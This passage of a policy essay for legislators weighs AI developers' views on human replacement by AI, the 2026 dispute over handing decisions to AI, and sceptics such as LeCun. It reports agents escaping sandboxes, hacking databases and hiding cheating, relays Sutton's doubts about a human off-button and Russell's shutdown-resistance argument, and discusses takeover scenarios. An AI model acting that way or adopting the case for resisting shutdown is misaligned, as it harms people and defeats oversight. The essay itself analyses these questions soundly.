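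Only the first step is in the essay. Altman wrote that a merge could take many forms, and his two examples were electrodes in the brain and a very close friendship with a chatbot, neither of which ends the species. The Truthdig article dismisses his chatbot example as not a true merge. A 2016 interview with *The New Yorker* supports the critics better. In it, he described uploading brains to the cloud as the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. He later signed up with a company, Nectome, to have his brain digitised after death. Those facts show what he wanted for himself. He also told the magazine that any future without a merge would end with humans enslaving AI or AI enslaving humans. The critics claim that, by his account, AI will enslave people who refuse to merge, but he did not say what would happen to people who opted out while others merged.

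The critics are right that *The Merge* never treats the survival of biological humans as valuable in itself, and a legislator could reasonably ask Altman whether he thinks it is.

Sam Altman's recent statements reject replacement. On 1 May 2026 he posted that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", and not "entities to replace them". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* promises systems that remain under human control, and rejects automating everything as both unfulfilling and dangerous. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) called that passage "a little new" when it appeared in June. A chief executive facing public anger over job losses would probably write such things whatever he believed, so they are only weak evidence of his views. But his 2017 essay is not strong evidence of the opposite view either.

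Musk used the bootloader image before Altman did. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just the boot loader for digital superintelligence, and that this looked increasingly probable. He sounded much more content in his October 2026 post, which said that the spread of superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for such a bootloader. He may now welcome replacement, or he may consider it likely and be looking for consolation. He has also said that he founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, to help humanity merge with AI, so he may not expect humans to be discarded.

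| Person | Attitude to replacement that the record supports | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec | Predicts and welcomes it | His own writing |
| Page | Welcomes digital successors, perhaps at humanity's expense | Two hearers' accounts of one argument |
| Sutton | Predicts it, accepts it and urges others to welcome it | Talks and interviews from 2015 to 2025 |
| Faggella | Advocates it if the successor is worthy | His own talks and interviews |
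| Altman | Predicts a merge or replacement, and prefers the merge | An interview in 2016 and an essay in 2017 |
| Musk | Predicts it, and on one reading now accepts it | Posts in 2014 and 2026 |

### How common the view is

No survey seems to have asked AI developers whether they would accept human extinction, so the evidence consists of impressions. Jaron Lanier thinks that few people hold this view but that those who do are influential. He also told Price that such sentiments came up regularly wherever AI researchers met socially, and said that some of them regard a preference for people over AI as a "mind virus". Price called the position "niche".

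Vox's reporter disagreed, and wrote that this was "not a fringe view". Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium, as did people from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. At a party afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it would be fine if no humans survived, since the human spirit would live on in systems trained on human text. His remark comes closest of all the evidence to showing that someone inside a leading company holds the view in full, but he was anonymous and speaking informally.

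Attendance is weak evidence that someone welcomes or accepts replacement by AI. One speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. If so, successionists are a small minority nearly everywhere else, perhaps including at the companies whose staff attended.

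The larger estimates depend on counting people who have not clearly said they accept replacement. Vox includes supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which amounts to accepting replacement. But the article also lists Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, for putting "e/acc" in his social media biography and investing in Verdon's company, and Altman for telling Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me". Both Tan and Altman may simply want AI to be developed quickly. Torres claims that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley, including those who fear AI, agrees that the future will be digital, but this groups people who predict replacement with people who want it.

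Even a small number of such developers could matter. Qureshi summarises a podcast guest's argument that so few people have the technical ability to build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs carry great weight in decisions that affect everyone.

### The argument for succession and the replies to it

Successionists start from the principle that a being's moral worth doesn't depend on its species, which many people accept without having thought about AI. It would be wrong to torture intelligent aliens, for example, whatever their biology. Faggella mocks the idea that all moral value should remain tied forever to "23 chromosomes". He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If machines could carry consciousness further, with forms of happiness that humans can't imagine, he sees no reason to insist that humanity keep carrying it.

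Sutton also argues that if AI systems are the offspring of human culture, then a world run by them is one more change of generations, though a large one. People don't usually mourn that their great-grandchildren will be strange to them. He told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to celebrate AI systems as offspring or fear them as outsiders. He also thinks that humanity's record is poor, and that having been here first doesn't entitle it to run the future.

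Sutton has also questioned human control of AI, asking Price whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. If AI systems ever have minds of their own, keeping them permanently under human command, subject to deletion whenever they disappoint, would look much like slavery. People with no sympathy for succession may still find this troubling.

The principle that species is irrelevant to moral worth does not by itself justify replacing humans with machines. It supports giving worthy machines a place alongside humans, but it also means that eight billion human lives count in full. Killing those people to make room for happier machines would be no better than clearing a country of its inhabitants to settle happier people there. To argue for replacement, successionists must add that creating more value in the future can justify destroying people who exist now,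 and far fewer people believe that.

The flame argument also requires the machines to be conscious, and there is no generally accepted test for that. If the successors turned out to have no experiences, replacement would put the flame out, which by Faggella's own standards would be the worst possible result. So a consistent successionist should be nervous about a race in which companies build ever more capable systems without knowing whether they are conscious.

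Patel answered the argument from descent in his interview with Sutton. He pointed out that Nazis were human, and that nobody would feel relaxed about handing power to a future generation of them merely because they were kin. Parents try to give children good values before the children gain power, and he suggested doing the same for AI. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone could agree on. Patel doubted it, but noted that this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education. The analogy between AI and children is also weak because children normally outlive their parents without causing their deaths.

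A mind that nobody has built can't be a slave, and people wrong no one by declining to build it. Sutton's worry about control would become pressing once such minds existed, which seems to be a reason to go slowly before creating them.

Vox's reporter replies differently, arguing that value is always value to someone and that humans are valuable to themselves. A successionist will answer that people once defended loyalty to their own race in much the same way. The comparison is fair up to a point, but racial loyalty was wrong mainly because of what it led people to do to others, and wanting one's own species to survive need not harm anyone. The reporter concedes that "human" has never been a fixed category, and that a humanism that forbids all enhancement of the species is no guide to the distant future.

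Sutton often relies less on these moral arguments than on inevitability. He gave Patel four steps:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is bound to happen. The four steps of his argument support a prediction about the long run, but they don't show when succession would come or what it would be like, and he allows that some versions would be bad. He has put the chance of something like human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. Even if all four steps are true, a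 law that only delayed the change, or made a violent version less likely, could be well worth having. The first step is also less secure than he suggests, because governments that agree about almost nothing else might agree on one prohibition.

### What these people want from governments

Sutton has said the most about policy. In May 2025 he gave the closing keynote at the Upper Bound conference in Edmonton as chief scientific adviser to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). He was also a research scientist at Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company. In the talk he objected to "centralized control" of AI, such as limits on computing power, efforts to align AI with people's goals, and letters calling for a pause. He found the arguments for these "eerily similar" to the arguments for controlling people, for instance by restricting speech, and thought fear drove both. He prefers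 "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit.

In Singapore that June, he warned that central authorities would abuse their power and become authoritarian, or would burden people's lives with "sclerotic friction", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He wanted to change AI systems' environment so that cooperating would be rational for them. His Openmind Research Institute makes all its work freely available so that no country can control it. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he told a Shanghai conference in September that the fear of AI was exaggerated and was being stoked by people who benefit from it.

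That last charge is a circumstantial attack on the warners, the same kind that critics make on Sutton. His case against central control should be judged on its merits. Many people who fear extinction also fear a world authority with power over all advanced computing. But his case is weaker against a bill for outside testing, which leaves developers free to pursue any goals they like with systems that pass. Cooperation for mutual benefit also depends on each side having something the other needs. In his own fourth step, Sutton says that the more intelligent party will gain the resources and the power. It isn't obvious what humans could still offer by then, or what would make the machines keep their side of the bargain.

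It is hard to know how much his view of succession contributes to what he says about central control. Amii's biography calls him a libertarian, and a libertarian who put the human species first might say the same things.

Among the others, attitudes to replacement are only loosely connected with positions on policy. Moravec and Page are not known for a position on any AI bill. Faggella's condition that the successor be worthy would be hard to meet without some control over which systems companies build. Altman asked for worldwide coordination in the same essay that critics call pro-extinctionist. Musk signed an open letter in 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher, campaigns for an international ban on building superintelligence. But Torres reports that Yudkowsky once said he would sacrifice all of humanity to bring superintelligent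 beings into existence if there were no other reliable way. His two positions are consistent if he thinks that the machines companies are likely to build would be worth nothing.

### Whether accepting extinction disqualifies an adviser

Critics of successionism can argue that legislators should ignore these developers on regulation. They can reason that nobody should entrust a task to a person who is indifferent to whether it succeeds, and these developers don't count as a loss the extinction that the rules are meant to prevent.

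The AI researcher David Krueger, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, told the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee why companies are racing to build something that their own leaders fear. He cited the belief that somebody else will build it otherwise, and the desire for money. He added that some people also "want to see humanity replaced by AI", an attitude he called "incredibly antisocial".

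Krueger attributed the wish for replacement only to "some people", and offered it as one motive among several. He did not ask the committee to disregard what developers say. In the same answer, he commended chief executives for acknowledging the risk and rejected the idea that talk of extinction was a corporate publicity stunt. He proposed restricting access to the huge quantities of chips and energy that the race requires, a proposal the committee could assess without knowing anyone's motives. His remark about replacement is more relevant to self-regulation. If some of the people building these systems would not mind the outcome that safeguards are meant to prevent, a promise of voluntary care is less reliable. How much less depends on how many such people there are and what they control, which Krueger did not try to estimate.

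The short argument is a reason to discount a recommendation, but not a factual warning. Suppose a city wants to save its cathedral and consults an engineer who would be glad to see it collapse. His advice not to spend money on repairs is useless, because he would probably give it whatever state the building was in. But he may report that the north tower is leaning and will fall within ten years. He could be right about that, and other engineers can measure the lean. His distaste for cathedrals is no reason to leave the tower unrepaired.

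Similarly, a successionist who says that AI may displace humanity is admitting something that a lobbyist trying to defeat the bill would deny. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of displacement without the bill at 30%, but opposes the bill because he doesn't mind displacement. The legislator can combine his estimate with her own values from the earlier example, in which the bill removes 20% of the risk, the loss is 1,000 and the cost is 5. The benefit is then 0.30 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 60, or twelve times the cost. If she believes his estimate, she has a strong reason to support the bill, even though he opposes it.

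She shouldn't believe the 30% too readily, though. A lobbyist who admitted that displacement was possible would be hurting his own case, which would be a reason to believe him. But an enthusiast may find the prospect thrilling, and he may have noticed that people are less likely to resist something they think inevitable. If he would predict displacement whether or not the evidence supported it, she learns nothing about p from his prediction. She does learn that his opposition to the bill doesn't come from thinking the risk is small, so she can't count his "no" as support for a dismisser's claim that it is.

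Sutton's factual claims are also harder to separate from his values than the cathedral example suggests, because words such as "risk" and "safe" express both. He told his Singapore audience that the outcome of AI development would be an "unalloyed good", and he told BetaKit that the concerns of AI's critics are "overblown". Most engineers who said "overblown" would mean that the feared event is unlikely, but Sutton has said that AI could displace us from existence, so he may mean that the event is likely and not so bad. A legislator who assumed the first meaning would lower her estimate of p because of a statement partly about L. She can avoid this by asking him about events, such as whether he expects living, biological humans to be running their own governments in 2100.

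The second premise, that the adviser doesn't count extinction as a loss, is also false of several people whom critics call successionists. In 2023, Altman described the bad outcome of AI as "lights out for all of us". Faggella would consider it a disaster if an unworthy machine caused human extinction. Even Sutton wants change to be voluntary. Since most people would refuse to be replaced, a rule that stopped companies from forcing replacement on them would serve his stated principle, whatever he thinks of regulators.

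The argument is strongest when the job involves discretion that others can't easily review. At a public hearing, legislators can ask a successionist what he wants, take that into account and check his claims with others. An official who decides which systems are safe enough to release makes many small judgements about doubtful evidence, and few outsiders see them. If he thinks extinction would be no great loss, he has little reason to err on the side of caution, even if he never lies. A government could reasonably refuse to appoint someone with this view to that post and still call him as a witness.

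## When a view held inside a company counts as the company's view

Sutton and Faggella speak for themselves, but a legislator will more often hear from a company, whose advice may pass through policy staff, lawyers and a chief executive first. If she learns that some people at the company hold an alarming view, she has to judge whether that view is likely to affect the advice. This attribution problem arises because a company can employ thousands of people who disagree about human extinction and still send a committee a single letter.

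### Ranking the evidence

She may know something about the company's official policy, its leader's writing, the behaviour it trains into its models, its internal documents and its employees' opinions. The table ranks these by how well they predict what the company will advise governments to do.

| Rank | Evidence | Why it predicts the advice | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Official policy, including bills the company drafts | It is the advice, or publicly commits the company to it | The company can drop it, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt |
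| 2 | The leader's writing over several years | The leader approves the advice and can change the policy | The leader writes for an audience |
| 3 | Behaviour trained into models | It takes work, and outsiders can test it | It concerns today's systems, not future ones or the law |
| 4 | Internal documents | Their authors didn't expect outsiders to read them | One may be a single person's draft or joke |
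| 5 | Employees' opinions | They may become policy later | Most employees have no part in the advice |

The order mostly reflects who controls the advice. A chief executive can overrule a policy team, and a policy team can ignore an engineer. Official policy ranks above the chief executive's essays because a company that has published a position must explain itself if it later tells a committee something different. The categories can overlap. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed a leaked draft of an AI bill from Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He thought the draft was stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the bill it modified. The draft was internal, but it belongs in the top row because it set out what the company wanted the law to be.

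Trained behaviour doesn't rank higher here because it is poor evidence of which laws a company will favour, though it does show how the company handles current risks. A company that meant to put AI systems in charge one day would still train today's models to accept human oversight, because it wouldn't yet trust them.

This ranking puts the most carefully prepared statements at the top and the most candid ones at the bottom because its purpose is to predict testimony. A company that has argued in public for human control will probably argue for it at the next hearing, whatever its engineers say in private. The order would be backwards if the legislator wanted to know what people at the company privately hope for. It would also be wrong for judging a promise of self-regulation, since staff make most of those decisions where no outsider can see them, and their private opinions could matter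 a great deal.

### The handover dispute of November 2026

A dispute about Anthropic, which concerned handover rather than extinction, involved all of these kinds of evidence. On 25 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, for the news site Axios, that executives at other AI companies objected to an idea it called "a common view inside Anthropic", namely that people should let superintelligent AI take over some of their decisions. Further down, the article described a consensus "among some employees", a much weaker claim, since any opinion is a consensus among the people who hold it. In a company of 3,000, a view held by only 5% of staff has 150 adherents, more than enough for a reporter to find. Because the sources were unnamed, readers can't tell how many there were or what they stood to gain. Axios told Castro, who covered the dispute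 for *Newsweek*, that it stood by the story.

Amodei replied the same day. He called the suggestion absurd and compared rule by AI to autocracy. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it produces better and faster decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. This is a stronger position than saying that AI is not yet good enough to govern, because it would still hold if AI became good enough.

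His rivals had already said much the same. On 22 November Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* conference that month, and Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, quotes Amodei using the same phrase. Jan Leike also disavowed handover, according to Mowshowitz. Leike had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic in 2024, and when he left OpenAI he said that its safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Bloomberg, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic*, 2024). Because he has criticised an employer in public, his disavowal is slightly better evidence than a spokesperson's would be.

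The leaders' stated positions therefore don't distinguish the companies. Only the internal slide that Mills cited or the details of Amodei's statements over the years could do so.

### The "god in a box" slide

Mills says the slide was about product vision, was several years old and came to light in a lawsuit. It described the better world Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz says the slide came from a 2023 presentation on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require. He doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval and says that Amodei was not the one talking. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in his newsletter Obsolete, attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and quotes more of it. In his version, the words are part of a question about what "our vision for a better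 world" is for the next 5, 10 and 15 years. The phrase about a god in a box is in brackets, and "(=infinity!?)" follows the 15.

The slide is probably from 2023, its purpose is disputed, and only Lovely names an author. Mills's link leads to an image on X, not to a court filing, so it doesn't settle these questions.

The fuller wording makes the slide weaker evidence. Its author was asking colleagues a question, and the punctuation suggests at least some joking. The phrase is also an odd way to describe a plan for handing over control, because AI researchers normally speak of a system "in a box" when its makers keep it confined, and a confined ruler is something of a contradiction. But someone who found the idea repellent would not think to write "utopia ruled by". And if Kaplan wrote it, it came from one of the few people who could turn an opinion into policy.

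Lawsuits also bring out a biased selection of a company's files, because the other side looks for the most embarrassing ones. Suppose that at a company with no plan to hand anything over, one slide in 1,000 contains a phrase as grand as this, and that its opponents obtain 2,000 slides. They would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one such phrase. At a company that did have such a plan, the chance would be close to 100%, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.16. These numbers are invented, but when there are enough files to search, a single phrase is weak evidence of such a plan, while a series of approved documents with the same message would be strong evidence.

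### Delegating tasks and ceding government

Amodei complained that the article confused AI governing society, which he opposes, with AI completing particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He has mixed views on AI doing such tasks.

One way to distinguish delegating a task from ceding control is to ask whether people still set the aim and can take the job back. A city that lets AI drive its buses has delegated a task, because the council decides where the buses go and can cancel the contract. If an AI system set the city's budget and nobody could overrule it, the city would have ceded part of its government.

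Most of the earlier remarks that Mills collected are about handing tasks to AI. In February 2026 Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and be "ordering humans or other AI systems around". That would give them authority over people, but inside a laboratory that its owners could close. He has also said that there will be many cases in which humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

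Two of Amodei's other remarks are harder to place. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans. He added that the AI's judgements could derive from human values, but deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. He has also argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. This appears to delegate only a task, but Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that rulers have always depended on the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that machines could free them from that dependence. A government that no longer needed its people's consent might leave nearly everyone without a say, even if humans still ran it. According to The Straits Times, Amodei's reply did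 not address his earlier remarks.

Each of a thousand decisions to automate might be reversible by itself, but nobody could reverse them all together because no one would remember how to do the work. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years humans will have no idea what is going on in finance, politics or science.

This matters most in AI research. Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock-market listing that each new Claude model "directly accelerates development of the next", and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Amodei wrote in November that the company doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously". Both can be true, since people may still choose what to build and review the result. But Amodei didn't say how much human supervision would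 be enough, and a legislator would need that figure, or a test for it, to write a rule.

### Ball's "silent consensus"

Ball, who runs OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, named the wider view in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026. The published version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods, all better than human competitors who use AI as an aid. Human managers would only slow the company down, so its owners would have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. If this happened across the economy, people would lose control of commerce without anyone having decided that they should, and markets might come to serve machines' demands more than people's. Ball allows that humans could do very well if the machines valued them highly, but they could also become irrelevant,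 or a small group could hold extraordinary power over everyone else. He uses "the silent consensus" to mean the end of human primacy, which is common to all these futures.

The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball as saying that this view is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think the outcome is good. He told Mills that the view is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles and that some people there do think the outcome is good, but he despises the view himself. As evidence against inevitability, he said that people who held the view five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. This suggests that their timing was wrong, but it is weaker evidence against the mechanism, which requires AI that outperforms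 people who also use AI. He conceded that if autonomous companies do start beating human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

The essay carries the same kind of note about personal views as the team's blog, so it should not be read as OpenAI's policy. But Ball joined the company to build a team shaping its frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so his opinions are much more likely than an engineer's to reach a committee in some form. The same standard should apply to every company. Anthropic need not answer for what unnamed employees told a reporter if OpenAI need not answer for an essay by its head of strategic futures on OpenAI's own website.

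### What the parties stood to gain

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, noted that Anthropic had gone public the week before and that its shares fell below their listing-day price as the row broke out. Its chief executive therefore had a strong reason to deny wanting to surrender human freedom. If he would always have denied it when it was false, and 95% of the time when it was true, the denial has a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, which makes it very weak evidence. His essays from before the listing are better evidence, though they come from the same record as the remarks about turning decisions over.

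OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic and would both benefit from a story that made Anthropic look like the company that wants machines in charge. Mowshowitz thinks "top AI executives" in the original article was largely a veiled reference to a claim that OpenAI often spreads. He offers no proof, but Altman's choice of words fits a commercial motive. Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for people losing all control over the future is "a terrible sales pitch".

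Wang's post came just after an Anthropic mathematician claimed, so far without verification, to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Wang as calling for the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path. A company whose rival seems to have pulled ahead has an obvious interest in the industry changing course, though the call could still be right.

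Public anger gave all of them a reason to talk about human control. Mills reported that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI because they feared it was feeding a backlash. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that week that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", by which he meant repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" while selling much the same products as everyone else. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. The accusation is fair, but it also applies to Amodei's remarks about democratic control unless he explains what Anthropic would do differently.

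Ball's critics also saw a commercial interest in his proposals. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* interpreted him as wanting to restrict information about AI to a trusted few, and said this would give a few companies, "presumably including OpenAI", a monopoly. That is a hostile paraphrase, and the critic is guessing that OpenAI would be included. A legislator who heard the proposal from OpenAI should still ask who the trusted few would be.

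### Who decided to build it, and what the plan is

Lovely accepts that Amodei often speaks about democracy, but argues that a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build machines that can replace human labour, and that no public has been asked that question. He says companies ask people how they would adjust the technology, then decide for themselves what to do with the answers. He cites an exercise in which Anthropic and a nonprofit invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude.

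His best evidence concerns timing. When CBS asked Amodei in September 2026 whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he might, to "the right combination of governments". He then retreated from "handing over" the technology and spoke instead of some kind of oversight or joint governance, which he said would take years. Yet he has written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2027. If both estimates are right, the technology could arrive before the oversight.

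Someone defending Amodei could reply that democracies have rarely voted on a technology before anyone built it. They usually let people build what the law doesn't forbid, and legislatures remain free to forbid this. Lovely compares AI development to an entrepreneur developing the first nuclear weapons while being merely open to government having a say. No public voted for those weapons either, but an elected government decided to build them, and no elected government made that decision for AI. Lovely's objection shows that a company can sincerely oppose rule by machines while keeping for itself a choice that affects everyone, but not that Amodei wants AI to govern. The legislator could test this by asking whether the company would support a law letting a public body stop it from training its next model.

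Mowshowitz doubts that any company has a workable plan for superintelligent AI that doesn't end with AI in charge. As far as he can tell, the alternatives people suggest are either worse or too unstable to last, and the only other option is not to build such systems. On his account, executives know that people don't want AI in charge but have nothing better to offer, so they fall back on agreeable phrases about democracy. If he is right, even a sincere disavowal tells legislators little about where a company's work will lead.

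The closest thing to a counterexample in Mowshowitz's own article comes from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI. Barak would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems and keep well-behaved systems ahead of badly behaved ones, so that the badly behaved ones never became capable enough to endanger the world. But he thinks this will fail on the current path. It would require a cap on the rate of progress, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. This is still a plan, and governments might supply the missing part. Mowshowitz's claim that nothing else could work is, as he acknowledges, a judgement about systems that don't exist yet.

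### The range of views among staff

Staff at the same company can hold very different views, and some people hold views that outsiders might expect from opposing camps. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 warning that AI could kill everyone, told the television host Jon Stewart that he also believes in the utopia AI companies promise. He described a society with no jobs, where people share the profits of a fully automated economy. The columnist Ezra Klein writes in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of his *New York Times* essay, that he has heard versions of this vision many times across AI companies. That future would leave people alive and rich, but Klein doubts they would keep control, and he thinks that if they gave it up they would never get it back.

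In September, Anthropic employee Evan Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His "we" could mean Anthropic, his team or people who share his concerns, which shows how easily one employee's opinion can look like a company's. Other employees worry about existing systems. According to Castro, more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that staff were asking whether some unreleased models could ever be safe to release.

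In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Applying this warning to a company as a whole would require knowing how many of its employees think this way, whether they control any important decisions, and whether colleagues who disagree could stop them. Even a handful could be dangerous if they decided how the company trains its most capable models, and they would matter more than a larger number without that influence.

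Many employees may feel unable to change course. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" observed that it is easy to oppose a handover to AI in principle, but that organisations give more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal. The writer Ruxandra Teslo told *The New York Times* that some people in Silicon Valley want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop themselves. For people like that, expecting a handover is a reason to support regulation. A legislator who mistook their pessimism for approval of a handover might assume they oppose a bill they would be relieved to see pass.

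## Developers who dismiss extinction risk

Dismissers usually want humanity to survive as much as the legislator does, so she can worry less about their aims than about a successionist's. They disagree with the warners about facts, mostly about how capable AI will become and whether a capable system would act against people, both of which determine p.

### LeCun's arguments

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He is the only one of the three who isn't alarmed about the risk of human extinction from AI. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris start-up.

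LeCun doubts that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, can reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mostly from text, which leaves out much of how the world works. Agenda Digitale's *AMI Labs* reports that in December 2025 he called it total nonsense to expect superintelligence from training LLMs alone, and said it could never work. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that he was milder in June 2026, when he told a Paris conference that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a month later he was again arguing that they are a dead end. A legislator would want to know whether he means "never" or "slowly", since only "never" would justify leaving LLMs out of her estimate of p permanently.

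LeCun's doubts about LLMs, even if correct, apply to only one kind of AI. His company is building another kind, "world models", which learn from cameras and other sensors, predict what will happen next and choose actions accordingly. He told the same conference that they might go "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". If they do, his doubts about LLMs will no longer be a reason to feel safe.

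*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that intelligence alone would not make machines want to dominate anyone. People seek power because evolution rewarded their ancestors for seeking it, and machines have no such history. Stuart Russell replies that a machine doesn't need to want power to resist control. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Money and computing power are also useful for almost any goal.

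LeCun told Forlini that in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to confine them, were leaky. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is also sceptical of extinction forecasts, says the agents violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. LeCun is probably right that they had no ambition to rule anybody. But Russell's argument doesn't require such ambition, and the agents did things nobody wanted while pursuing a task somebody had set. LeCun also called such incidents "totally preventable". If they are, a law requiring better sandboxes could remove much of the risk, which means a high r in the earlier inequality.

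LeCun's remedy is to give machines fixed objectives. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that predicts the outcomes of several courses of action and picks the one with the lowest total cost. Engineers write part of the cost function by hand, and training can't alter that part. If it assigns an enormous cost to injuring people, the agent will reject any plan that it predicts will injure someone. This might well be more robust than an LLM's learned refusals, which users can sometimes get around with persuasive prompts. But it works only if the engineers can define injury in terms the machine can measure. If the fixed part counts only the injuries that the sensors detect, the agent could rate a harmful plan as safe because the plan begins by covering the sensors. LeCun's competitors are also under no obligation to adopt his design.

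In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun added that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman AI could suddenly appear and take over. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he also said developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, given proper safety standards. Jets are safe partly because governments won't let airlines fly uncertified models. LeCun has long opposed regulating research while accepting rules for products. The legislator's bill would apply at release, when research becomes a product, so by his own comparison he ought to find it tolerable.

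### Andreessen, Ng, Huang, Zuckerberg and Bezos

Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error. He wrote that AI is code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a chess program can beat people who are trying to stop it without being alive. Andreessen also complained that no observation could prove the fear wrong, but if that were true, none could support his confidence either. He wants companies and open-source developers to be free to build AI, with misuse punished under existing law. His firm helped found a super PAC that opposes mandatory safety testing before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

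Andrew Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu when he said in 2015 that he didn't worry about evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He now runs AI Fund, which creates AI start-ups, and sits on Amazon's board. In 2023 he accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. He would regulate applications but not the underlying technology, just as a government regulates guided bombs but not the electric motors inside them. On those grounds he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Ng's distinction works less well for AI agents than for motors, because rules on applications might not cover an agent that leaves its test environment before anyone has made it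 into a product.

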